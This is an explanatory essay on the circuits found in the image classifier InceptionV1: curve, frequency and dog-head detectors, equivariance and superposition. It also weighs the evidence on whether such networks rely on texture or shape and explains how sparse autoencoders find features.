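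Boundary detectors mostly respond the same way whichever side has the high frequency. For example, neuron 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries, and frequency detectors for a change across a vertical line excite it strongly whether the change is from fine to smooth or smooth to fine. This makes sense because the sharp object in a photograph may be on either side of a boundary.

The ReLU makes this possible. Let t be the total for one frequency detector before the ReLU. An ideal detector for the opposite direction has the total −t, and a boundary neuron that adds their outputs receives

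max(0, t) + max(0, −t) = |t|

In the simplified example, both images with a border now give 2, and both uniform images give 0. No weighted sum of the two texture factors could produce these outputs. Without the ReLU, t and −t would cancel, and the boundary neuron would receive nothing. *Visualizing Weights* shows that this cancellation makes texture seem irrelevant to 3b:345 when researchers multiply out the weights.

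Frequency detectors can also inhibit a later neuron where a boundary should be absent. For example, neuron 3b:314 detects a double boundary. Some frequency detectors excite it where a boundary should run, and others inhibit it where the object should continue unbroken.

These findings fit the interpretation of the fifteen neurons. If the neurons responded to some unrelated property of textured photographs, we would not expect boundary detectors to align them so neatly with the boundary. However, the ranking measures the size of the weights, not how much worse the boundary detectors would perform without this input. Fewer than half of the top 20 neurons detect boundaries, so boundary detection is the largest known use of the frequency detectors but far from the only one.

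### The dog-head circuit

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a four-layer circuit ending in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

For three layers, the circuit detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate, mirrored pathways. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Both pathways then excite the final neurons.

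Position matters at every step. Head detectors excite a neuron for a head joined to a neck only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the region in which a left-facing head excites the final neuron extends from the centre in one direction, and the region for a right-facing head extends in another, so the snout can end up at the same point in both cases.

Because of the mutual inhibition, the circuit behaves a little like an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Strong evidence for a left-facing or right-facing head excites the final neurons, but evidence for both in the same place partly cancels before it reaches them.

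A much simpler detector could also have recognised heads that face either way, by adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout largely regardless of their position. It would need no separate pathways, no inhibition between them and no final step to combine them, but it would also respond to a snout on the wrong side of the eyes. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had produced the more elaborate solution. They also note that some parts of heads influence the final detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways.

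Other networks seem to use something like the jumble. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) rendered three-dimensional objects from nine viewpoints and recorded AlexNet's responses. Its late layers responded similarly to left and right views of faces, chairs and animals, while its convolutional layers mostly distinguished them. The similarity appeared at the first layer whose neurons receive input from the whole image. Replacing that layer with a plain average over all positions gave nearly the same result.

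The researchers then kept only the quarter of the pixels that contributed most to the responses and shuffled them in patches. The left-right similarity largely remained, so it depended mainly on which local features were present and much less on their arrangement. A neuron's response to heads facing either way is therefore not enough to show that there are two separate pathways. For InceptionV1, evidence of separate pathways has to come from the weights or from experiments on the weights.

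Farzmahdi and colleagues also suggest why networks come to treat the two directions alike. They trained networks of one design on photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored. When mirrored digits had the same labels as the originals, the network responded similarly to left and right views of faces, which it had never been trained to recognise. When mirrored digits had their own labels, this similarity was low, although the images were the same. ImageNet's labels also disregard direction, so a beagle has the same label whichever way it faces. That accounts for the last step of the dog-head circuit, but not for why InceptionV1 first separates the two directions.

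The most direct evidence that the separation matters comes from the earlier editing test, where removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused errors on right-facing animals. If the network detected only a jumble of parts, there would be no reason to expect the damage to depend on direction. The result also suggests that the more direct routes could not make up for the loss, at least on the images the network got wrong.

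However, Olah reported the test in a single line of a 2020 talk, without error rates, the number of images or any result for animals that faced left. If the network's recognition of those animals had worsened as much, the neuron would be important for recognising animals whichever way they face. Olah and colleagues planned to analyse the circuit in depth in a later article and test their account by editing the weights, but Distill lists no such article in the series.

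Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found a similar arrangement with a different method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, which helps with polysemantic neurons. Bozoukov applied one to each of several middle layers of the same trained InceptionV1. Separate features for left-facing and right-facing animals in layer mixed4b both connected to one feature for animal faces in layer mixed4c.

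To trace the connections, Bozoukov removed the activation most closely related to a feature and looked for the activation in the next layer that changed most. This is useful support for the final combining step because it intervenes on the network rather than only reading its weights. But it is a single example, and it does not test whether the two directions inhibit each other.

### Absence of colour, and circles

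Some smaller circuits are easier to follow. One neuron in mixed3a detects black-and-white areas, and almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. Roughly, it computes

NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 ...)

As an invented example, suppose the neuron has a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 from every colour detector. With no colour present, its activation is 1. If any colour detector reaches 0.5, the activation falls to zero. Real activations vary continuously, so the logic is approximate. The neuron could help the network recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

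Related neurons in mixed3a respond to black and white on one side and colour on the other. In the next layer, neuron 3b:208 combines several of them to detect an area without colour in the centre of its patch. Its five strongest inputs look like differently oriented borders. *Visualizing Weights* multiplies out the weights to the layer before and shows a simpler pattern, in which these inputs together respond to the absence of colour in the middle. For 3b:345, however, multiplying out the weights hides the influence of texture.

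Circle detectors depend even more plainly on arrangement. A small circle detector in mixed3a combines early curve detectors with a cruder circle detector from the layer before. The curves have to bend around a common centre. Curves that bend away from the centre excite a different neuron, which the OpenAI group calls an evolute detector. The two kinds of neuron can use the same curve detectors and differ only in how those detectors are arranged.

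One step earlier, short edges can also be combined into two different shapes. They form a small circle when they lie at right angles to the lines running out from a centre, and a starburst when they lie along those lines. In both pairs, the network builds different shapes from the same parts by positioning the weights differently.

### Equivariance and union over cases

A circuit motif is a wiring pattern that recurs in many circuits. Olah and colleagues borrowed the term from systems biology, where it refers to recurring patterns in networks of genes or neurons. They expect that motifs may eventually be more useful than individual circuits, because understanding one motif makes every circuit that contains it easier to understand. Two motifs account for much of the structure described so far.

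Equivariance is the more common one in early layers. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant under a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the ten curve detectors, x is an image and f(x) is the list of their ten activations at one position. On the left-hand side, g rotates the image. On the right-hand side, g moves each activation to the next detector in the list. If the two sides agree, rotating the image has the same effect as shifting the activations.

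The weights have a matching symmetry. If a transformation T turns both an earlier neuron a and a later neuron b by the same amount, then the connection between them keeps its strength, and only its spatial pattern turns:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues describe how such families begin and end. The high-low frequency circuit begins one by placing two factors without orientation in a series of rotated arrangements. Other circuits end one by combining its members into a neuron without orientation. For example, neurons that detect a border between green and purple at different angles can combine into a neuron that detects green in the centre surrounded by purple. The weights of this later neuron form the same pattern as those of the frequency circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

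Besides rotated families, there are families of colour neurons for different hues and circle detectors for different sizes, with the detectors for larger circles in later layers. In the middle of the network, rotated families become less common and mirrored pairs more common. One mirrored pair detects a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each neuron in the pair on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other, and dog detectors do the reverse.

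Some of these families lack a member that the pattern predicts, and some members are wired slightly differently, so a researcher who studies one neuron and assumes the rest match may miss an exception.

To guard against seeing patterns that were not there, Olah and colleagues predicted that, if they had identified the families in InceptionV1 correctly, similar ones would appear in a network designed to contain rotated copies of neurons. They trained such a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which the design forced half of the neurons to have sixteen rotated copies. It developed families of curve, boundary and fur detectors, although its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it. The result supports their description of the features, but it doesn't show how common equivariance is in ordinary networks, since the new design imposed it.

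*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) replaced most of the sorting by eye with an automatic method. Gorton rotated and mirrored each photograph to produce 32 versions and recorded mixed3b's activations for each one. A second network learned a dictionary of features that could predict all 32 sets of activations from the original version alone. The method could then match features that were transformed copies of one another.

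The resulting groups largely agreed with the families that researchers had identified by hand. The method also recovered the expected symmetries, with line features matching themselves after half a turn and curve features only after a full turn. Because Gorton chose the transformations in advance, the method could not discover other kinds of family. Gorton also reanalysed the same trained network, so the results do not show that a retrained network would develop the same families. But they do show that the families are not merely a product of how the OpenAI group sorted the neurons.

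The other motif is union over cases, in which the network detects several versions of something separately and a later neuron responds to any of them. The dog-head circuit does this for the direction the head faces. Complex Gabor neurons in the second layer do it for which side of an edge is darker, and boundary detectors do it for changes of frequency. The two motifs often occur in sequence, because an equivariant family provides the separate cases that a union combines.

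The order of these steps matters because a network that discarded direction at the start could not use it to check whether the parts of a head were in the right places. Keeping the cases apart lets the network make this check before it discards direction.

### Three senses of reuse

When people say that a network reuses its parts, they can mean that one feature feeds into many later features, that one wiring pattern recurs, or that one component is used for many tasks. The circuits in InceptionV1 provide much more evidence for some of these claims than for others.

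The evidence for reuse is strongest for features that feed into many later ones. Curve detectors contribute to detectors for circles, spirals and evolutes, and high-low frequency detectors contribute to those for boundaries, bumps and textures. The later neurons also use these inputs in ways that fit what the earlier features are thought to detect. Most of this evidence comes from reading weights, which shows that a connection exists and makes sense, but not how much each later feature depends on it.

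The layout of the network gives some indirect support. Many layers of InceptionV1 consist of four parallel branches that cannot exchange information until the end of the layer. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that all 30 curve-related features of mixed3b are in a single branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰ if features were assigned to branches at random. In mixed3a, all nine detectors that distinguish black and white from colour are in the corresponding branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.

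Voss and colleagues suggest that related features gather in one branch because they can share preparatory steps. During training, the first half of a branch would learn to compute what the second half uses, and the second half would develop features that suit what the first half computes. This is plausible, but these branches also have larger patches than their neighbours, which may suit some features better. Patch size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the branches in the two layers have the same patch size but specialise in different things.

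There is also good evidence that wiring patterns recur, though it comes mostly from selected examples. The circuit that detects black and white against colour is wired like the one for high and low frequencies, with two general factors on opposite sides. The pattern that turns small curves into a small circle also turns large curves into a large circle several layers later. This repetition makes the weights easier for a person to read but doesn't reduce their number, because each circle detector has its own weights, which training had to set separately. A program, by contrast, can reuse a function by calling one stored copy. Olah and colleagues compare equivariance to an inlined function, which a compiler copies into every place that needs it.

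Nobody has established how common these patterns are across the whole network. In 2020, Olah listed how widespread circuit motifs are as an open question, and pointed out that the usual methods for finding them systematically rely on graphs with few connections, but the layers of a trained network have many.

These circuits provide no direct evidence that one component serves many tasks, because InceptionV1 has only one task, labelling photographs. The nearest equivalent is a component that helps to recognise many classes. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, report that such sharing in AlexNet is extensive in the first layer and rare near the output, where the median connection belongs to the circuits of only 3 of 1,000 classes. To show reuse across tasks, researchers would need a network that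 performs several tasks, and an experiment in which disabling one component impairs more than one of them in the way its function predicts.

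## Do these circuits show that the network computes more than surface statistics?

The surface statistics of an image are facts about which small patterns it contains and how often, regardless of where they are. A network could label many photographs correctly by using nothing else. The argument that InceptionV1 does more than this has three premises:

1. Some of its neurons respond to properties that people can name, such as a curve at a certain angle, and not just to things that tend to accompany them.
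2. The weights leading to these neurons compute the property from simpler ones, by a rule that depends on how the simpler ones are arranged.
3. Later neurons use the result in the way its meaning predicts.

Therefore, the network contains a structured algorithm with intermediate variables.

This conclusion is only about what exists inside the network. We would need further evidence to show that such algorithms drive the network's classifications or are typical of the whole network. A circuit might work exactly as described and still have little influence on the classifications, and the network might contain only a few such circuits among thousands of neurons that work differently.

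### How well the premises hold

The first premise is well supported for curves, because the neurons respond to drawings of curves without clocks or wheels around them. It is less well supported for dog heads. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated but still differ in important ways.

The second premise has the best evidence, because some detectors respond to how features are arranged, which a tally of features could not do. A curve detector's weights change sign with position and orientation, and a high-low frequency detector gives opposite results when two textures swap sides.

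InceptionV1's curve detectors have to combine evidence over a wider area than any BagNet can, because the curves look almost straight within a small patch. An arc of radius r departs from a straight line by about c²/8r over a width of c pixels. For the typical radius of 60 pixels, that is only about 2 pixels over a width of 33 pixels, the largest patch that a BagNet uses. But a curve still covers only part of a photograph, and the network could go on to tally curves over the whole image, which a sceptic might still count as using surface statistics.

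The third premise rests mostly on reading weights, which does not show how much the later neurons depend on the result.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that InceptionV1 contains structured algorithms. One good example is enough to show that such algorithms exist, and the curve circuit is one. It is harder to establish whether they also determine the network's labels, and the main competing evidence comes from experiments on what networks need to classify photographs.

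### High accuracy without arrangement

Brendel and Bethge made their BagNets by modifying ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They replaced most of its 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which cannot combine neighbouring positions, so each output of the last convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide. With patches of this size, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

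The most informative patches show how this is possible. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs are holding the fish up. They recognised bridegrooms mainly by where the suit meets the neck.

Whether ordinary networks actually work like BagNets is a separate question, which Brendel and Bethge tested in two ways.

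They first scrambled photographs with a method that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, another standard classifier, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise.

Brendel and Bethge also covered patches of a photograph separately and then together. If a network only adds up evidence from separate patches, and covering one patch lowers a class score by 2 while covering another lowers it by 3, then covering both lowers it by 5. VGG-16 behaved much like this when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from simple addition, so they must combine distant parts of the image more. Brendel and Bethge did not test InceptionV1, and the networks they did test differed enough that it would be risky to guess its result.

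### Texture against shape

Geirhos and colleagues tested InceptionV1 under its other name, GoogLeNet. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture matched different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The researchers then compared how often people and each network chose the shape's category or the texture's, ignoring all other answers.

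People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. GoogLeNet chose it in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1%, VGG-16 in 17.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that shape circuits drive classification, because it concerns the architecture in which researchers found the circuits. But GoogLeNet still chose the shape in almost a third of the cases, so the result does not imply that the network ignores shape or lacks the circuits.

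A second experiment suggests that the training images are largely responsible for the preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. This network classified 81% of the images with conflicting shape and texture by their shape. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. ResNet-50 can therefore learn more than local texture, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to make it do so.

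### What the re-examinations found

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later identified three flaws in the test that used images with conflicting shape and texture. The texture in each image also carried colour and fragments of shape. Texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more space than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

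Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They blurred away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
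|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

The standard network performed fairly well without fine texture but failed on the smallest pieces. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training makes them rely less on local shape.

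That overturns the simplest version of the texture hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the network puts whole objects together. A 6 × 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel patch that a BagNet scores would cross a cut. A network that only counted small pieces of outline could therefore fail in the same way. The shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results.

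Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the conflicting images. Many were hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they identified the shape in an average of only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual score also hides such failures because it is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

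Kim and colleagues made separate images of pure shape and pure texture. They found the correct answer's rank among all of a network's labels and averaged the reciprocals of these ranks, so first place counts as 1 and second as 1/2. By this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture. The older images gave a texture preference of 0.77. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

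Kim and colleagues chose categories that are easy to recognise from shape alone, such as hourglasses, or from texture alone, such as strawberries. Their result shows that the network can use both kinds of information, but not how much each contributes to the label the network gives an ordinary photograph.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks use the arrangement of an image's parts. It uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both images, so it can't score by detecting the pieces without their arrangement. Guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time.

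Across 86 trained networks, scores on the anagrams ranged from almost nothing to nearly human level, and BagNets scored at about chance. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar ImageNet accuracy, 76% and 75%. The first, trained on category labels, scored 24% on the anagrams, and the second, trained on images paired with text, scored 78%.

Training on repainted photographs greatly increased the networks' preference for shape on the older conflicting images but barely changed their anagram scores. This suggests that a network can pass the older test by using pieces of outline rather than the arrangement of the whole object. The old choice between texture and shape left out this possibility, the one that matters most for the circuits argument.

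### How a network can contain shape circuits and still rely on local cues

A class score adds up many kinds of evidence, and a shape circuit may supply only one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network computes

cat score = 2 × (cat-head shape) + 3 × (cat fur)

elephant score = 2 × (elephant-head shape) + 3 × (elephant skin)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. An ordinary photograph of a cat gets 5 for cat and 0 for elephant. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 for cat and 3 for elephant, so the network labels it an elephant. The head circuit has worked perfectly, and may have checked the position of every eye and ear, but the texture outweighed it.

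The same example shows why ablation can be hard to interpret. If a researcher removes the cat-head detector, the ordinary photograph still scores 3 for cat and 0 for elephant, so the label does not change. Removing the fur detector instead leaves a cat score of 2, which is still enough for the cat label. Neither feature seems necessary when removed alone, even though the two together account for the whole score.

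Shape circuits can also work at a smaller scale than the object. A network may be sensitive to how the parts of a dog's head are arranged, but then combine the head with the fur, the collar and the lawn regardless of how they fit together. Such a network would pass a test of composition on the head but fail the visual anagrams. Some shape features may also have little influence on the output. According to Burgert and colleagues, earlier studies found shape features in the deeper layers of networks that did not use them consistently for classification.

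The evidence that circuits drive InceptionV1's labels is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they exist. The best evidence that they affect labels is still the briefly reported edit to the dog-head circuit. A more informative experiment would remove the curve detectors and, separately, an equally active set of other neurons. If the network uses curve detectors to recognise curved objects, removing them should impair its recognition of bowls and wheels more than its recognition of objects with straight sides. In some trials, the researchers would also need to remove texture detectors, to find out whether texture had been making up for the loss of the curve detectors.

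### Objections to reading algorithms from weights

Some critics doubt the methods themselves. Feature visualisation is an obvious target because reading the weights depends so much on it. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), also led by Geirhos, questions its reliability. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed how to alter a network so that a feature's visualisation becomes a picture chosen in advance. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) extends this kind of manipulation to whole circuits.

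These attacks require tampering with the network, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with InceptionV1. But they show that a visualisation may not reflect what a neuron normally does, which matters a lot to an inspector who has reason to distrust the network's developer. Photographs and drawings provide independent checks on the curve detectors, but researchers have published much less besides visualisations and dataset examples for many neurons in later layers, so the objection is stronger there.

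The many small weights are a different problem, because their individual sizes do not show whether they are harmless noise or a major influence. That depends on whether they are coordinated. When researchers multiply out the weights, each curve detector has 25 weights from each of the 256 neurons in the previous layer, or 6,400 in all. Suppose 6,000 of them have a size of only 0.01 and every input has an activation of 1. Their total will typically be about 0.8 (0.01 × √6,000) if their signs are random, but 60 if their signs all agree.

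The handmade curve network works without copying the unexplained weights, which suggests that they are not essential for detecting curves. However, leaving some of them out may account for its weakness with colour and texture. Pruning the original network down to the explained part would show how much these weights matter, and a large drop in performance would count against the explanation.

Researchers can also easily invent a plausible story after seeing the weights, and someone who expects a curve detector may overlook whatever does not fit. Olah and colleagues reply that editing the weights can disprove a claim about a circuit. They also note that the high-low frequency detectors confused them at first, so in that case they cannot simply have found what they expected.

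This answer is good for circuits that researchers have tested in ways that could have failed. For instance, the handmade curve network might have responded quite differently from the original. The answer is weaker for the dog-head circuit, which has had much less testing of this kind. A second team could interpret the same weights without seeing the first team's labels. That would not correct for the researchers' choice of which circuits to study, but this choice affects how common such circuits seem to be, not whether these particular ones exist.

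### Do residual networks refine instead of compose?

Another objection is that many successful networks don't seem to build objects in steps at all. In a residual network, such as ResNet-50, each block adds its result to its input:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the list of activations that enters block l, and fₗ is what the block computes from them. A shortcut carries xₗ past the block, where fₗ is added to it. If each addition is small, the network seems to adjust its description of the image gradually, which looks less like building a car detector from wheel and window detectors. InceptionV1 has no such shortcuts, so its sequence of lines, curves and circles might be peculiar to older designs.

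Blocks that add their results to the list can still build complex features from simpler ones. One block can detect lines and add them to the list, and a later block can use those lines to detect a curve and add that too. A block's contribution also need not be a small correction to existing features. The equation describes how results travel through the network, while the functions fₗ determine what it computes.

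Olah and colleagues report curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50, a residual network. This is evidence that residual networks can have such features, but it doesn't show how they compute them. By Olah and colleagues' own standard, researchers would also have to find the same pattern of weights between the matching features. This may be difficult in a residual network because several blocks may contribute to one feature, in which case no single set of weights would show how the feature is computed.

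### The same picture from different internals

If accuracy does not show whether a network uses arrangement, it may also not show how well organised the network is. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Each internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display everything the neuron does as one image.

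One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring with small random changes. Kumar and colleagues converted the network into a layered one without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures looked identical.

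The two networks' internal neurons differed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained a patchwork of irregular patterns and represented the two sides as symmetrical only at its output.

Changing individual weights revealed the same difference. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changes to single weights distorted the skull in ways that had no clear meaning.

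Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, through several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that features that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

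Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was just as orderly along directions that combine several neurons. They looked at the activations along other directions and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network was still disordered, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways.

The difference also affects what a network can learn next. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained both kinds of network to change part of a picture and then change it back. In one test, they trained the networks on only part of the skull while its mouth opened and closed, and measured the damage to the rest. The Picbreeder networks preserved the parts they were not being trained on much better than networks trained from scratch.

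Lehman and Stanley found the same with the function |x|, which a network can compute exactly by summing two ReLUs, the rule that InceptionV1's boundary detectors use. When they trained networks on a new slope using only positive values of x, a handmade network that used this rule mostly kept the two sides matched. Ordinary trained networks had fitted the original function closely but forgot much more about the negative side.

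The advantage held only when the new task suited the existing organisation and, for |x|, only when the changes came in small steps. When Lehman and Stanley painted an X on one side of the skull, every network forgot a great deal. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks also increased forgetting, which suggests that further training by gradient descent can erode an orderly representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes an attempt to encourage order during training with a penalty that favours regular patterns like those in Picbreeder networks.

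These experiments show that networks can perform equally well with very different internal structures. Good organisation therefore cannot be inferred from good output, but the case for circuits in InceptionV1 does not depend on that inference, because it starts from the weights. If anything, the experiments make it more important to examine a network's internal structure.

Kumar and colleagues' results provide little evidence about how disordered InceptionV1 is. They studied simple networks that each learned one picture, and they note that convolutional networks may behave differently because they share weights. Convolution makes InceptionV1 use the same weights to detect a feature at every position, but training did not produce similar sharing across orientations. Its ten curve detectors have separate sets of weights, so the network solves the same problem repeatedly, although much more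 regularly than the patchwork in the network trained to produce a picture of a skull.

InceptionV1 also contains clearer signs of entanglement, such as superposition. In the layer after the car detector, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. They suspect that this saves neurons and works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. A readable circuit in one layer thus feeds into a much less readable arrangement in the next, so the clarity of the best-known circuits is poor evidence that the rest of the network is as easy to understand.

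## How much of one network do the understood circuits account for?

In 2020, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". He put the share at about 80% for early vision, the first five layers, which would be about 845 of their 1,056 neurons. The other 2,150 or so understood neurons would then make up about a quarter of the roughly 8,950 in the rest of the network.

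Olah describes reverse engineering as two steps, understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights between them. This estimate counts neurons, so it covers only the first step. The OpenAI group sorted the 1,056 early neurons into families, but spent only a few minutes on many of them. It suspected that some families were real and treated many others as categories of convenience. The two families it examined most closely, the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, make up a quarter of 1% of the network. Including every neuron that the handmade curve network imitates brings the total only into the hundreds.

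Olah told his audience that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try to understand completely.

### Neurons that resist description

Some neurons are hard to describe because they fall between two levels of abstraction. Many in layer mixed3b detect something more complex than a simple shape or texture but not specific to an object. A few seem partway to detecting animal body parts but still respond to many other things.

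Polysemantic neurons are a more serious obstacle. Neuron 4e:55, in one of the later layers, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, so the neuron has several meanings rather than responding to a subtle property that all these things share, such as a curve or a sheen.

Olah and colleagues explain why this makes circuits so hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them acts on 25 pairs of meanings. Perhaps only one pair matters, and the effect on the other 24 is interference that other weights have to cancel. The weight alone can't show which pair matters. With a third such neuron in the path, there are 125 combinations.

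The car detector in layer mixed4c suggests how neurons that respond to unrelated things arise. It detects only cars, but the next layer spreads its signal over neurons that mainly detect other things, such as dogs.

The network computes a clean car feature and then, in the next layer, mixes it into neurons that also detect dogs. If it had never separated cars from dogs, the mixed neurons might be an unavoidable result of how it detects both. Because it separates them first, Olah and colleagues conclude that the mixing is in some sense deliberate.

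Superposition is possible because a layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. If each feature has its own direction, the layer can hold many more features than neurons, with some interference between them.

A small example with invented numbers shows how later neurons can separate the features again. One neuron fires with a strength of 1 for beagles, and a second does the same for poodles. A car makes both fire with a strength of 0.7. If n₁ and n₂ are the two activations, three neurons in the next layer can compute

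beagle = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

poodle = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1.1)

| In the image | n₁ | n₂ | Beagle | Poodle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Beagle and poodle together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Two neurons represent three features, and the first three rows are correct. In the last row, two dogs in the same place look like a strong car, and neither dog is detected. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together at the same position.

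### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions shared among many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder does this for one layer at a time, and training it leaves the original network unchanged. Let h be the list of activations at one position in the layer. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the procedure is as follows:

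1. An encoder turns h into a longer list of feature activations, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The function σ is often a ReLU, so no feature activation is negative.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary.
3. A loss function scores the result. In the simplest version, it is L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ |zᵢ|.
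4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss over a very large number of recorded activations.
5. Researchers interpret each feature as they would a neuron, for instance by looking at the photographs that activate it most.

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation of the features, weighted by the constant α. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the second term as creating competition, because activating a feature lowers the loss only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Another common version, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

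Suppose a car produces activations of (0.7, 0.7) in the beagle and poodle neurons, and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for beagles, (0, 1) for poodles and about (0.71, 0.71) for cars. The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations exactly from the beagle and poodle directions, with an activation of 0.7 for each, or from the car direction alone, with an activation of 0.99. The penalty is 1.4α for the first reconstruction and 0.99α for the second, so it favours the car direction.

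Like the later neurons in the example, the method would represent a beagle and a poodle together as a car, because the penalty for that is 1.41α instead of 2α.

### What the dictionaries found in InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. In mixed3b, some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others were additional detectors that filled gaps between them.

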